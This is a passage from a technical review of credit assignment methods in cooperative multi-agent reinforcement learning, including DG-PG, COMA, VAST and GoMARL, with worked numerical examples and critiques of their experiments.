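Yang and Liu did measure the noise in policy gradients. They used a congestion game in which each of $N$ agents places one unit of demand on one of $N$ resources. The capacity $c_k$ of each resource is a random number between 0.5 and 1.5. If $x_k$ agents choose resource $k$, the shared reward is

$$r = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{x_k^2}{c_k}$$

so crowding a small resource costs the most. The game lasts one step, which makes it possible to calculate the true gradient. Yang and Liu gave the agents fixed random policies, sampled 4,000 joint actions, and measured how far the estimated gradients were from the true one. They repeated this for five random draws of the capacities and policies.

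The variance rose 640-fold, from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, while the team grew 300-fold. This is somewhat faster than linear growth, though Yang and Liu call it almost linear. One likely reason is that the number of resources grew with the team, which also made each agent's choice less predictable.

They then trained agents on a simulated cloud computing task. Each agent assigns an arriving job to one of $N$ servers, and the shared reward penalises long queues and energy use. The comparison includes MAPPO, IPPO and Yang and Liu's own method, descent-guided policy gradient (DG-PG). The three performed about equally well with two agents but not with five or ten. Rewards closer to zero are better.

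| Method | Training episodes | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DG-PG | 200 | −10.97 | −9.69 |
| MAPPO | 500 | −21.63 | −29.40 |
| IPPO | 500 | −23.04 | −28.71 |

This fits the idea that cross-agent noise gets worse with team size, but larger teams also had more servers to choose from, and DG-PG used extra knowledge about good load levels. All three methods used simple linear models because MAPPO and IPPO had failed to learn good policies with ordinary neural networks in about 20 attempts with two or five agents. Some of those runs settled too early on a poor action, and in others the critic learned too slowly. Team size alone cannot explain these failures, since they occurred with as few as two agents.

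### Guidance from an analytical model

DG-PG gives each agent a second learning signal that does not depend on the shared reward. For cloud scheduling, queueing theory suggests that the total load should be split among servers in proportion to their capacity. This split is the reference, $\tilde{x}$. After each step, the algorithm compares the actual loads $x$ with the reference and adjusts agent $i$'s estimated advantage $\hat{A}_i$, the amount by which its action turned out better than expected:

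$$\hat{A}_i^{DG} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{A}_i - \alpha\, (x - \tilde{x}) \cdot z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is how much agent $i$'s action changed the loads, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the guidance. Suppose an agent places a job that needs four processor cores. If the chosen server ends up 10 cores above its reference load, the product of the two numbers is 40 and the agent learns to avoid that choice. If the server ends up 5 cores below, the product is −20 and the agent learns to repeat it. Only the chosen server matters, so the noise in this signal does not grow with team size as long as no server's load changes much in one step. In the congestion game, the signal's variance levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onwards.

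Yang and Liu prove that, with the best choice of $\alpha$, the variance of the combined signal stays bounded as the team grows. The best $\alpha$ approaches 1 as the team grows, so a very large team learns almost entirely from the reference rather than its reward. In their experiments with 100 or more agents, they fixed $\alpha$ at 0.9, which cuts the variance from the shared reward a hundredfold but still lets it grow with the team. In the congestion game with 1,500 agents, the shared reward would still contribute a variance of $0.1^2 \times 5{,}700 = 57$, compared with less than 2 from the guidance.

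In cloud scheduling, DG-PG came within 10% of its final reward in fewer than ten episodes on average, at every size up to 1,500 agents. With 1,500 agents it scored −10.41, slightly better than the −10.66 of Best-Fit, a central rule that puts each job on the fullest server with room for it. Best-Fit was better with ten agents. In the largest tests, each agent chose a group of servers and a fixed rule picked the server within it. Choosing groups at random with the same rule scored only −29.01, so the agents had learned something useful. DG-PG also beat two standard controllers in a power-generation task with 10 to 1,500 generators. After training, the agents act without the reference.

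The method requires that moving towards the reference improves the team's expected reward from every state. Yang and Liu prove that such moves even out the load in cloud scheduling, but they assume that a more even load improves the reward. A warehouse would need a similar model of where its robots ought to be, and many tasks have no such model. Yang and Liu did not run QMIX or any other value-decomposition method, so their results do not show how the method compares with them.

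### Subtracting what the teammates did

An older remedy needs no reference. *Difference rewards* compare the team's reward with what it would have been without the agent, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. A common version replaces the agent's action with a default action $c_i$, such as standing still:

$$D_i = r(s, \mathbf{a}) - r\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)\big)$$

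where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ are the teammates' actions. In the warehouse example, the other 49 robots contribute the same amount to both rewards, so their contributions cancel if the simulator repeats the same random events. Robot 1 then needs no more than 64 steps. Any change in its action that raises $D_i$ also raises the team's reward, because the subtracted reward does not depend on what robot 1 did.

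*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) describes practical drawbacks of difference rewards. These rewards usually require a separate simulation for each agent, so a team of fifty needs fifty extra simulations per step, and a sensible default action can be hard to choose. They also give no credit to agents whose actions are rarely decisive, for example when five robots lift a shelf that needs three (see "When the best action depends on what teammates do").

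Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA, avoids the extra simulations by using a central critic. During training, the critic estimates the team's future reward for the joint action. COMA then subtracts a baseline, which is the average estimate over agent $i$'s possible actions while the teammates' actions stay fixed:

$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')\big)$$

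Suppose the critic predicts a team reward of 300 if robot 1 takes the short route and 299 if it takes the long one, and the robot takes each route half the time. The baseline is 299.5, so the short route has an advantage of 0.5. If the teammates act worse and both predictions fall by 20, the advantage is still 0.5. The critic takes the teammates' actions as inputs and has one output for each of robot 1's actions, so it doesn't need an output for every joint action.

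Kuba and colleagues proved that, with this baseline, their bound on the extra variance no longer depends on the number of agents. The bound is $(\epsilon_i B_i)^2/(1-\gamma^2)$, which depends only on how much agent $i$'s own action can matter. Yang and Liu list COMA's variance as growing with $N$ but don't derive this, and the proof contradicts it when the critic is exact. A learned critic is different because it trains on the shared reward and its errors need not cancel. If the true values are 300 and 299 and the critic's predictions are each off by 1% in opposite directions, the estimated difference is off by about 6, while the true difference is only 1.

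Kuba and colleagues tested COMA only on easy SMAC maps because it performs badly on harder ones. They also derived a better baseline, which gives more weight to the actions an agent seldom takes. In a small example, an agent chooses among three actions worth 2, 1 and 100 with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the new baseline lowers the variance from 1,015 to 673. When they added it to MAPPO, it reduced the variance of the gradient's size by 40% with 27 Marines on 27m_vs_30m, and raised the win rate from zero to 90% on another SMAC map.

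### Ignoring irrelevant teammates

An agent often affects only a few others. If robot 1's action cannot change what happens in distant aisles, the rewards from those aisles add only noise to its updates. *Partial reward decoupling* leaves those rewards out of the updates. If robot 1 affects only itself and four neighbours, it then needs about 320 steps in the warehouse example, even on a team of fifty.

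Kapoor and colleagues combined this idea with MAPPO. Their method trains a critic that predicts each agent's future reward and uses attention to decide which other agents' actions matter for the prediction. If the critic for agent $j$ gives almost no attention to agent $i$, then agent $i$ ignores agent $j$'s reward. A softer version multiplies each reward by the attention weight. Both versions need a separate reward for every agent, which a task with one shared reward does not provide.

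The largest test had 24 agents in three groups of eight. Each agent had to reach a target and lost points only if it hit a member of its own group. The critic learned to attend mainly to agents in the same group, although it was not given the grouping as a rule. Kapoor and colleagues also tested the method on six other tasks, including three StarCraft battles in SMAClite. The soft version did best on every task except Pressure Plate, where QMIX beat it. Part of its advantage over QMIX may come from the individual rewards, which QMIX's shared team value does not use separately.

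To check whether partial reward decoupling reduces noise, Kapoor and colleagues took policies from different points in training and calculated 100 independent gradient estimates with each method. Plain MAPPO had large spikes in variance that partial reward decoupling mostly avoided. This is more direct evidence of noise reduction than a higher score, but they did not repeat a task with different numbers of agents, so the results don't show how the benefit changes with team size. They acknowledge that the method offers little when most agents affect each other.

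They propose another version for shared rewards, which trains a critic to predict the team's total future reward and divides the actual total among the agents in proportion to the attention each one receives. It performed consistently well in their tests, but the division does not remove cross-agent noise. If a teammate has bad luck and the total falls by 10%, every agent's share falls by 10% unless the proportions change.

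### Dividing reward over agents and time

The problem is harder still when the team receives its reward only at the end of an episode. An agent then has to work out which of its actions mattered as well as how much it contributed compared with its teammates. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, divide the final reward $R$ over both agents and time steps:

$$r_{i,t} = w_{i,t}^{\text{agent}}\; w_t^{\text{time}}\; R$$

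The time weights sum to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights sum to 1 at each step, so the parts sum to the original reward. If thirty robots earn 60 points over 100 steps, the average part is 0.02 points.

A network with attention over agents and over time learns the weights. It estimates each agent's contribution by comparing groups of agents with and without that agent. It also takes the final outcome as input, so the same action can get a different weight in a successful episode than in a failed one. Training the network to predict the agents' actions as well helps it learn which events matter.

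TAR² learned faster and reached better final results than two earlier redistribution methods, AREL and STAS, on SMAClite and Google Research Football, a simulated football game. Because all three trained their agents with MAPPO, the comparison shows that TAR² divides a delayed reward better than those methods. It does not show that TAR² does better than QMIX.

Redistribution gives agents more frequent feedback, which should help most in long episodes. But every part is a positive fraction of the same final reward, so redistribution has the same weakness as dividing a shared total by attention. A robot that blocked an aisle during a successful shift still receives a small reward, and a teammate's bad luck still lowers every robot's reward.

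### When a reward-sharing team is too large

The methods so far start from a given team. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, asked how many agents should share a reward in the first place. In their setting, each agent earns its own reward and then splits it equally, so every member of a team of $n$ receives the average

$$TR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R_j$$

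Sharing rewards can help agents learn useful actions that bring no direct reward. Suppose visiting one location unlocks a reward at another. An agent on its own gets nothing when it unlocks the reward, and may not connect the visit with the reward it collects later. If a teammate is at the other location to collect the reward, the agent gets half of it immediately. Radke and colleagues prove that in some tasks, adding teammates makes such immediate feedback more likely.

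They also give a theorem about what happens as $n$ grows. The average of the agents' rewards approaches a fixed number whatever any one agent does, so its variance falls to zero. They equate the information in the team's behaviour with the entropy of the reward, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and conclude that this information also falls to zero. The argument assumes that all agents have the same reward function, that their policies stay fixed, and that each learns only from its own observations and actions. The agents' rewards must also vary independently enough to average out.

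Lower variance does not always mean lower entropy. Suppose each agent independently earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. As the team grows, the variance of the average reward falls, but the entropy of the average rises from 2.2 bits with five agents to 3.9 bits with fifty, because the average can take more values. Dividing the total reward by the number of agents, $n$, rescales those values but does not change the entropy.

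In this example, teammates' randomness still obscures each agent's contribution. With five agents, the average reward carries 0.17 bits of information about whether a particular agent earned 0 or 1. With fifty, it carries only 0.015 bits. The information falls roughly in inverse proportion to team size, which matches the growing number of steps in the warehouse example. It stays above zero for any finite team, so a team of fifty can still learn with enough data.

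Radke and colleagues tested their ideas by changing the size of a single team, so their experiments do not compare one large team with several smaller ones. The simplest task, 4-States, has one location that unlocks a reward, one where agents collect it and two that are useless. A single agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and a team of two earned 66.5%. Larger teams did worse, and their agents learned nearly equal values for all actions. These agents visited the unlocking location too often and the collecting location too rarely.

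In Cleanup, agents can pick apples, which grow only if others clean a nearby river. Teams of two and four earned the most per agent and divided the work clearly. In the team of four, two agents cleaned different parts of the river while the other two picked apples. In the team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them mostly covered the same stretch. Teams of two to four also did best in Neural MMO, a survival game in which agents gather food and water.

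Part of the decline in Cleanup may simply come from more agents sharing the same apples, since Radke and colleagues did not enlarge the map as the team grew and they report average reward. The agents' behaviour is better evidence of a learning problem, because their choices stayed more random in larger teams, as one would expect if the reward carried little information about their own actions. The 4-States results avoid the problem of limited supply because they are measured against the best result possible for each team size.

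These agents learned independently, without a mixer or a central critic, so Radke and colleagues distinguish their setting from value decomposition. Their results suggest that sharing rewards within small teams can help when each agent's own reward is known. When a task provides only a single reward for the whole team, there are no individual rewards to regroup, so value-decomposition methods group the agents' values instead (see "Mixing sub-team values instead of agent values").

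## Mixing sub-team values instead of agent values

One remedy for a mixer that learns poorly from eighty agent values is to give it fewer inputs. Phan, Ritz and colleagues (2021) designed *VAST* (value function factorization with variable agent sub-teams) to relieve the bottleneck they suspected in flat decomposition (see "How the mixing network grows with the team"). VAST divides the agents into sub-teams, adds up the agent values within each, and mixes only the totals.

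### Two levels of mixing

The designer first picks a sub-team ratio $\eta$ between $1/N$ and 1, which sets the number of sub-teams for $N$ agents:

$$K = \lceil \eta N \rceil$$

At each time step, every agent belongs to exactly one sub-team $G_k$. The value of a sub-team is the sum of its members' agent values, and an upper mixer $\Psi$ combines the $K$ sums into the team value:

$$Q^G_k = \sum_{i \in G_k} Q_i(h_i, a_i), \qquad Q_{tot} = \Psi(Q^G_1, \dots, Q^G_K)$$

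The upper mixer can be a sum, QMIX's mixing network, QTRAN or any other mixer that satisfies IGM. Phan and colleagues used a plain sum within each sub-team because it adds no settings to tune and accepts any number of members, which lets sub-teams grow and shrink from one step to the next.

With the smallest ratio, $\eta = 1/N$, all agents are in one sub-team and the mixer receives a single number. Larger ratios give the mixer more detail but need more computation. For large teams, Phan and colleagues recommend a ratio above $1/N$ but far below 1.

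Training works as follows:

1. The agents act on their own histories, and the team receives its shared reward.
2. An assignment rule places each agent in a sub-team, using the agent's identity, its history and the state.
3. The algorithm adds up the agent values in each sub-team. An empty sub-team counts as zero.
4. The upper mixer computes the team value. Training reduces its squared error and adjusts the mixer and the agent values together.
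5. If the assignment rule is a learned one, the algorithm updates it as well.

### Why separate choices still work

Phan and colleagues prove that VAST keeps the IGM property under any assignment of agents to sub-teams, provided the upper mixer satisfies IGM for the sub-team values. The proof has three steps:

1. Because the upper mixer satisfies IGM, the best joint action is the one in which every sub-team maximises its own value.
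2. A sub-team's value is a sum, so it is highest when each member takes the action with its own highest agent value.
3. Every agent is in exactly one sub-team, so these choices give one action per agent and together form the best joint action.

The argument holds only if the sub-teams stay fixed while the agents compare actions. If the assignment depended on the actions, one agent changing its action could move other agents to different sub-teams. VAST's assignment rules avoid this because they use only identities, histories and the state.

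The theorem's guarantee also depends on the upper mixer satisfying IGM. In their main experiments, Phan and colleagues used QTRAN as the upper mixer, which penalises violations of IGM but does not rule them out, so the guarantee is approximate.

### Eighty agents in twenty sub-teams

With 80 agents and a ratio of 1/4, there are 20 sub-teams, each with four members if they are equal in size. Suppose the members of one sub-team have agent values of 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.9. The mixer receives their total, 2.2, and the totals of the other 19 sub-teams. In the two-layer QMIX design, each mixer input adds 2,080 parameters, so going from 80 inputs to 20 removes 124,800. The parameters that depend on the length of the state remain.

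The saving makes credit coarser. By the chain rule, the derivative for agent $i$ in sub-team $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} = \frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial Q^G_k} \cdot 1$$

so all members of a sub-team get the same derivative. If it is 0.5 and the team's error is +3, all four agents receive a signal of 1.5, even if one of them spent the step attacking an empty cell. A flat QMIX mixer could use 80 different weights at that step, while VAST can use at most 20. The team's error also still contains the luck of all 80 agents, so grouping does nothing about that part of the cross-agent noise.

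VAST can therefore represent fewer team values than QMIX. *Appendix for Multiagent Q-learning with Sub-Team Coordination* (2022) points out that, at any single time step, VAST is a special case of monotonic mixing. A flat mixer could reproduce it by giving equal weights to the members of each sub-team. If VAST does better than QMIX, it must be because VAST is easier to train.

With a sum as the upper mixer, the sub-teams make no difference at all:

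$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in G_k} Q_i = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i$$

Summing agent values within each sub-team and then adding the sub-team totals gives the same team value as VDN. Grouping also has limited effect in QTRAN, because its sum of agent values is the same for every grouping. The sub-teams can change only the inputs to QTRAN's unrestricted team value.

### Four assignment rules

Phan and colleagues compare four ways to form the sub-teams. The costs are worst cases per agent and time step.

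| Rule | How it assigns agents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draws a sub-team for each agent at every step, all equally likely | Constant |
| Fixed | Assigns each agent permanently by its identification number | Constant |
| Spatial | Clusters agents by their positions | Grows faster than linearly with $N$ |
| Learned | Uses a network that outputs a probability for each sub-team | Grows linearly with $N$ |

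The fixed rule assigns each agent to a sub-team by the remainder when its number is divided by $K$, so with 20 sub-teams, agents 1, 21, 41 and 61 are always together. The spatial rule uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, with only $K/2$ clusters, so it divides the 80 agents into ten clusters. Training with the spatial rule took about twice as long as with the other rules.

The learned rule treats the choice of sub-team like an action and trains it with a policy gradient. If the network $\mathcal{X}_\theta$ places agent $i$ in sub-team $k$, the update to its parameters is

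$$g = \Big(R_t - \sum_{a} \pi_i(a \mid h_i)\, Q_i(h_i, a)\Big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \mathcal{X}_\theta(k \mid i, h_i, s)$$

where $R_t$ is the discounted reward that the team goes on to collect. When the team does better than agent $i$'s values predicted, the network becomes more likely to choose the same sub-team again in a similar situation. Phan and colleagues call this a meta-gradient, since the assignment affects how the other networks learn.

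The agents act without knowing their sub-teams, so the return $R_t$ would have been the same if the network had drawn a different one. This signal therefore contains almost no information about which groups help the agents learn. Suppose two sub-teams are equally likely and the term in parentheses is 4. Drawing sub-team 1 pushes the network towards sub-team 1, drawing sub-team 2 pushes it equally hard the other way, and the two pushes cancel on average. The same holds for any number of sub-teams, because $\sum_k \mathcal{X}_\theta(k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \mathcal{X}_\theta(k) = 0$. Random pushes can still change the network, for instance by making it favour a few sub-teams and rarely draw the rest.

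### Three tasks in small and large versions

StarCraft had fewer than 30 agents per team, so Phan and colleagues built three tasks that could be larger.

In Warehouse, robots on a grid pick up orders of five items at work stations and take each item to the matching drop-off point. The team earns 1 for each delivered item and each completed order, and loses 0.5 for each collision and 0.01 at every step. Each robot sees a 5 × 5 area, and an episode lasts 50 steps.

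In Battle, the agents fight an equally large army whose members follow a fixed rule of approaching and attacking any agent they see. Each fighter has three health points. An agent receives a reward of 1 for a hit or kill, −0.1 for attacking an empty cell, and −0.5 for being hit or killed. An episode lasts up to 100 steps.

GaussianSqueeze has a single step. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and the reward depends only on the total $\zeta$:

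$$r = \zeta\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\zeta - 400)^2}{200^2}\right)$$

The best total is about 445, which earns about 423.

The baselines were QMIX, QTRAN and independent learning. VAST used the learned assignment rule, a ratio of 1/4 or 1/2, and QTRAN as its upper mixer. Phan and colleagues trained every algorithm 30 times on each task and compared the average learning curves.

| Task | Small version | Middle version | Large version |
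|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 4 robots: QTRAN learns slightly faster than VAST | 8 robots: VAST with ratio 1/2 is best, then QTRAN | 16 robots: VAST is ahead, and all baselines do poorly |
| Battle | 20 agents: VAST is slightly ahead of QMIX and QTRAN | 40 agents: VAST is slightly ahead | 80 agents: VAST is well ahead |
| GaussianSqueeze | 200 agents: VAST, QMIX and QTRAN are equal | 400 agents: VAST is ahead | 800 agents: VAST is well ahead |

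The flat methods were competitive in the small versions but fell behind in the large ones. A ratio of 1/2 usually gave faster progress at first. In the large versions of Warehouse and GaussianSqueeze, but not Battle, 1/4 later overtook it. Phan and colleagues take this as a sign that the upper mixer becomes a bottleneck again when it has too many inputs.

The VAST paper also compared upper mixers, but only in the small versions of the tasks and with a ratio of 1/2. QTRAN did best in Warehouse and Battle, and the choice made no difference in GaussianSqueeze. The paper does not report results for VAST with QMIX's mixer in the large versions, so it is an open question whether sub-teams would help QMIX itself with 80 agents.

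### Fewer inputs or better groups?

VAST both reduces the number of mixer inputs and groups particular agents together. Comparing the four assignment rules can show which of these changes matters. Phan and colleagues ran the rules in the large versions with a ratio of 1/4, but left out the spatial rule in GaussianSqueeze because its agents have no positions.

Learned groups did best in all three tasks, but in Warehouse and GaussianSqueeze, random groups also clearly beat the best flat method. A robot's random sub-team changes at every step and has nothing to do with its work, so most of the benefit there cannot depend on finding the right teammates. This is especially clear in GaussianSqueeze, where the reward depends only on the total, so the agents are interchangeable and no grouping makes more sense than another.

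In Battle, random groups cut the mixer's inputs from 80 to 20 but did only about as well as the best flat method, so reducing the inputs was not enough by itself. Fixed groups are just as arbitrary, yet they nearly matched learned ones. Their membership doesn't change, so the mixer can learn what each input represents. Stable membership seems to have mattered more in Battle than a sensible choice of members.

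Spatial groups also did no better than the best flat method in Battle. This is weak evidence against grouping neighbours, because the spatial rule made half as many groups. In addition, k-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so the same mixer input may have represented a different part of the battlefield from one step to the next.

The best evidence that the learned sub-teams are meaningful comes from pictures of trained teams in Battle. The learned rule put agents far from the enemy in one sub-team and agents close to it in another. A third sub-team appeared when the armies clashed and disappeared once the enemy was weak. In some runs, part of the army fled while another part attacked, and the sub-teams roughly matched this split. Spatial clusters showed no such relation to danger.

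The same pictures show that only a few of the 20 available sub-teams had any members, so the mixer received two or three totals for 80 agents, far more compression than the ratio of 1/4 suggests. In Warehouse with 16 robots, the set of sub-teams in use stopped changing within an episode, so there is little sign that the grouping adapted to the situation. Since the meta-gradient carries almost no information about which groups are useful, the learned rule may have done well because it settled on a few fairly stable groups.

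Phan and colleagues did not report results for VDN, a simple control, in the large versions. VDN has no learned mixer, so it avoids the problem of a mixer with too many inputs. In the small versions, VAST with a sum on top, which is equivalent to VDN, learned steadily. If VDN had matched VAST with 80 agents, the lesson would have been to drop the mixer instead of grouping its inputs.

### What else changed with team size

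GaussianSqueeze keeps its target of 400 as the team grows, so adding agents also changes the reward for random choices. If 200 agents choose at random, their total is about 900 and the reward is 1.7. With 800 agents, the total is about 3,600 and the reward is below $10^{-100}$, which is effectively zero. The larger team starts with no reward to learn from, so the game tests how a method learns when the reward is near zero and barely changes, as much as how it divides credit.

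Training was also short. Phan and colleagues set the number of episodes by how long VAST needed in the small versions and used the same number in the large ones. The algorithms updated their networks once every ten episodes, or 300 times in Warehouse, 200 in Battle and 1,000 in GaussianSqueeze. The main settings came from a search on Warehouse with 4 robots and Battle with 20 agents. The flat methods may have needed only more data or different settings, as QMIX did with 27 Marines.

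The methods also didn't get equal computing time. In Battle with 80 agents, a run took about two days for VAST with a ratio of 1/4 and a day and a half for the flat methods. In GaussianSqueeze with 800 agents, a run took 2.7 days for VAST and 0.6 days for the flat methods, so a flat method could have trained more than four times as long before matching VAST's computing time.

### Agent values as a baseline

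In ordinary QMIX, each agent takes the action with its highest agent value. Phan and colleagues instead gave every agent a separate policy and trained it by actor-critic learning, because value-based methods are very sensitive to how quickly exploration ends. This let them compare all the algorithms on the same terms, but it also meant that agents no longer chose actions directly from their agent values.

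The policy update has the same form as the update to the learned assignment rule, with the agent's action in place of its sub-team. The team's return is the same for every agent, and the agent values appear only in a baseline, which is an average that does not depend on the action the agent took. Subtracting this baseline can make the updates less noisy, but it doesn't change their average direction.

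Suppose VAST learns that moving north is worth 2 more than moving south for some robot. In QMIX, the robot would go north. In VAST, the policy never uses that difference, and learns to go north only if the team's return tends to be higher when the robot does so. For a given set of policies, QMIX, QTRAN, independent learning and VAST all update each agent's policy in the same direction on average, and differ only in how noisy the updates are.

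According to the bottleneck hypothesis, agents rank their own actions badly because the mixer gives them poor signals. VAST helped large teams in these three tasks, but the experiments measured final performance under a training scheme that does not use this ranking. They therefore provide little evidence about whether sub-teams improve credit assignment when agents act on their agent values.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that sums may be too restrictive inside sub-teams in some tasks, and they leave nonlinear versions to later work. Adding more levels of summed groups would not help, since the result would still be a sum. They also suggest a mechanism that tunes the ratio automatically.

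### Later comparisons

No independent study appears to have tested VAST with 20 or more agents. Later studies have used it as a baseline on SMAC, but mostly with about ten agents or fewer, and Phan and colleagues say it should help least in teams that small.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2024) report in *HARP* that VAST won 98.1% of battles on 8m and 91.9% on 8m_vs_9m, but only 43.7% on MMM2 and none on corridor. Their own method, which also learns groups, won 93.7% on both MMM2 and corridor, even without the human advice it is designed to use. Duan, Lu and Xuan (2024) ran VAST, QMIX and several graph-based methods five times each on six maps in *Group-Aware Coordination Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. All of them learned about equally well on the two easiest maps, 8m and 1c3s5z.

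Zang and colleagues also tested VAST and criticise it for needing the number of groups in advance. For the learned rule, this number is only an upper limit, since sub-teams can stay empty. They also left VAST out of their comparison of mixer sizes because, they say, it adds up agent values linearly. VAST does this within each sub-team, but a QMIX or QTRAN mixer that combines the sub-team values would have parameters to count. If their version also summed the sub-team values, it was equivalent to VDN.

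Other methods offer some evidence on whether the choice of group members matters. *SIGMA* (2026) pools information within groups of agents on SMAC maps such as 5m_vs_6m. Groups that adapted to the situation did best, followed by random groups of the same sizes, and then by a single group of all agents. Both compression and the choice of members seem to help, although a team of five agents leaves little to compress.

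For larger teams, the closest evidence comes from Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues (2026), in *SCoUT*. Their critic predicts one value per group, and each agent's baseline is a weighted average of these values:

$$V_i = \sum_{g=1}^{M} P_{ig}\, v_g$$

Here $v_g$ is the value of group $g$ and $P_{ig}$ is the degree to which agent $i$ belongs to it. Because membership is a matter of degree, two agents in roughly the same group can still have different baselines for credit assignment, which VAST's sums cannot provide. The algorithm draws new groups every ten steps, and the groups also influence which teammates an agent sends messages to.

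Vora and colleagues tested this on Pursuit, where several agents must surround each target to catch it. With 20 pursuers, the full method caught 94% of the targets, compared with 57% without grouping. With 40 pursuers the figures were 93% and 10%, and with 100 they were 88% and 41%. Grouping helped at every size, but removing it also removed the group-level critic and the guidance on messages. The comparison also didn't include random groups, so a team of 100 might have done nearly as well with those.

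## Learning which agents belong together

An algorithm that learns how to group agents needs some signal of whether two agents belong together. In VAST, the team's return provides almost no such signal, because the agents act the same way whichever sub-team they are in (see "Mixing sub-team values instead of agent values").

Vora and colleagues use the critic's predictions instead. Their grouping network learns from the signal

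$$A_i = \sum_g P_{ig}\,\big(v_g - v_{\sigma(g)}\big)$$

where $P_{ig}$ and $v_g$ are the membership degrees and group values from before, and $\sigma$ is a random reshuffling of the groups. Suppose three groups have predicted values of 10, 4 and 1, which average 5. An agent wholly in the first group gets a signal of +5 on average, and one wholly in the third gets −4. The signal therefore favours groups with high predicted values, whether or not their members have anything to do with each other.

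GoMARL, a method by Zang and colleagues, uses the mixer's weights to find agents whose values have little effect on the value of their current group, and regroups them.

### How GoMARL moves agents between groups

The grouping works as follows:

1. All agents start in one group.
2. For each agent, a small network turns the agent's history into a vector of mixing weights $w_i$. These weights set how much the agent's value counts towards its group's value.
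3. Training adds a penalty, $\sum_i \|w_i\|_1$, which is the sum of the absolute sizes of all the weights. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero, while the team's error pushes back on the weights that help to predict reward.
4. At regular intervals, the algorithm compares each agent's weight with the average in its group. An agent below 70% of the average moves to the next group. Agents that leave the last group start a new one.
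5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the groups stop changing.

Suppose four robots in a group have total weights of 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.4. The average is 0.85, so the threshold is about 0.6 and the fourth robot leaves the group. The other three now average 1.0, and all stay. Zang and colleagues use a relative threshold because the weights never reach zero and a fixed cut-off would not suit groups of different sizes.

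Agents only move to later groups, so an agent that leaves a group too early can never return to it. No group can become empty, because its highest-weighted member always stays. A team of $n$ agents can therefore have at most $n$ groups, and the grouping must settle after at most $n(n-1)/2$ moves, which is 45 for ten agents and 3,160 for eighty. Sorting a large team could be slow, since an agent needs at least 19 adjustments to reach the twentieth group.

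A low weight shows that an agent contributes little to its group's value, but not which teammates it should join, so Zang and colleagues use trial and error. Agents that move to the same group train together for a while, and any that still contribute little move again.

### Mixing within and between groups

VAST adds up the agent values in each sub-team, so every member gets the same credit. GoMARL instead uses a small two-layer mixing network inside each group. The first layer uses the agents' own weights $w_i$. The second layer's weights come from a group state, which GoMARL computes by pooling short descriptions of the group's members.

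A second network then mixes the group values into the team value. Its first-layer weights come from the group states and its second-layer weights from the full state. By the chain rule, the credit of agent $i$ in group $g$ is

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} = \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_g} \cdot \frac{\partial Q_g}{\partial Q_i}$$

and the last factor can now differ between members. If the group's derivative is 0.5 and two members have derivatives of 0.9 and 0.1, a team error of +3 gives them signals of 1.35 and 0.15.

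GoMARL also changes how the agents act. An encoder turns each agent's recurrent summary into a description $e_i$, and another network uses $e_i$ to produce the last layer of that agent's own network. The encoder trains on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{SD} = \sum_{i \ne j} I(i,j)\,\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

where $I(i,j)$ is −1 for agents in the same group and +1 for agents in different groups. This makes descriptions similar within a group and different between groups. Agents can then behave differently although they share all their parameters. Each agent computes its description from its own history, so execution needs no communication.

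### Results on StarCraft and football

GoMARL matched or beat a well-tuned QMIX on all six SMAC maps (see "How the mixing network grows with the team"), with five runs of 10 million steps per method. No team had more than ten agents, so these results do not show how learned groups would work in teams of dozens.

The football tests used even smaller teams, with two, three or four attackers, and only a goal earned a reward. GoMARL, tuned QMIX and QPLEX all did well in the drill with two attackers. GoMARL did best in the drills with three and four attackers, and it was the only method to earn more than half of the available scoring reward in all three drills.

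### Did the groups make the difference?

Zang and colleagues tested this by keeping GoMARL's networks and changing only the groups. On corridor, where six identical Zealots face 24 Zerglings, a single group learned faster than the other fixed arrangements, but its results varied widely between runs. Putting each agent in its own group or splitting the six into two groups of three made learning steadier but slower.

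On the MMM2 map, where the team has Marines, Marauders and a Medivac, grouping agents by unit type beat most alternatives but did worse than learned groups. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where the team has three Stalkers and five Zealots, grouping by type did about as well as learning the groups, because the algorithm learned exactly that grouping. Dividing the team into three mixed groups of Stalkers and Zealots worked poorly.

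These comparisons also changed how similar the agents were. The encoder's loss pushes all the descriptions together when there is a single group, and apart when each agent has its own group. Either arrangement could therefore perform poorly because the agents are too similar or too different, even if the mixing works well.

On the corridor map, GoMARL put agents 1 and 2 in one group and the other four in another. The pair drew most of the enemies away and died, while the four killed the rest. Zang and colleagues take this as evidence that the groups make sense, but GoMARL's training loss encourages different groups to behave differently, so the grouping may have caused the division of labour rather than reflected it.

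Zang and colleagues also tested the specialised agent networks by adding them to tuned QMIX, QPLEX, VAST and RIIT on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. All four improved, though none overtook GoMARL. Without these networks, GoMARL did much worse. They acknowledge that regrouping may slow early learning, and conclude that GoMARL needs both the grouping and the networks. Its advantage therefore depends partly on the networks, which also help methods without groups.

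### Clustering agents by their histories

Liu and Li (2025), in *HYGMA*, group agents whose recent histories look alike. Their method has four steps:

1. At intervals of 100,000 steps on SMAC, the algorithm measures the distances between the agents' state histories and links each agent to its nearest neighbours.
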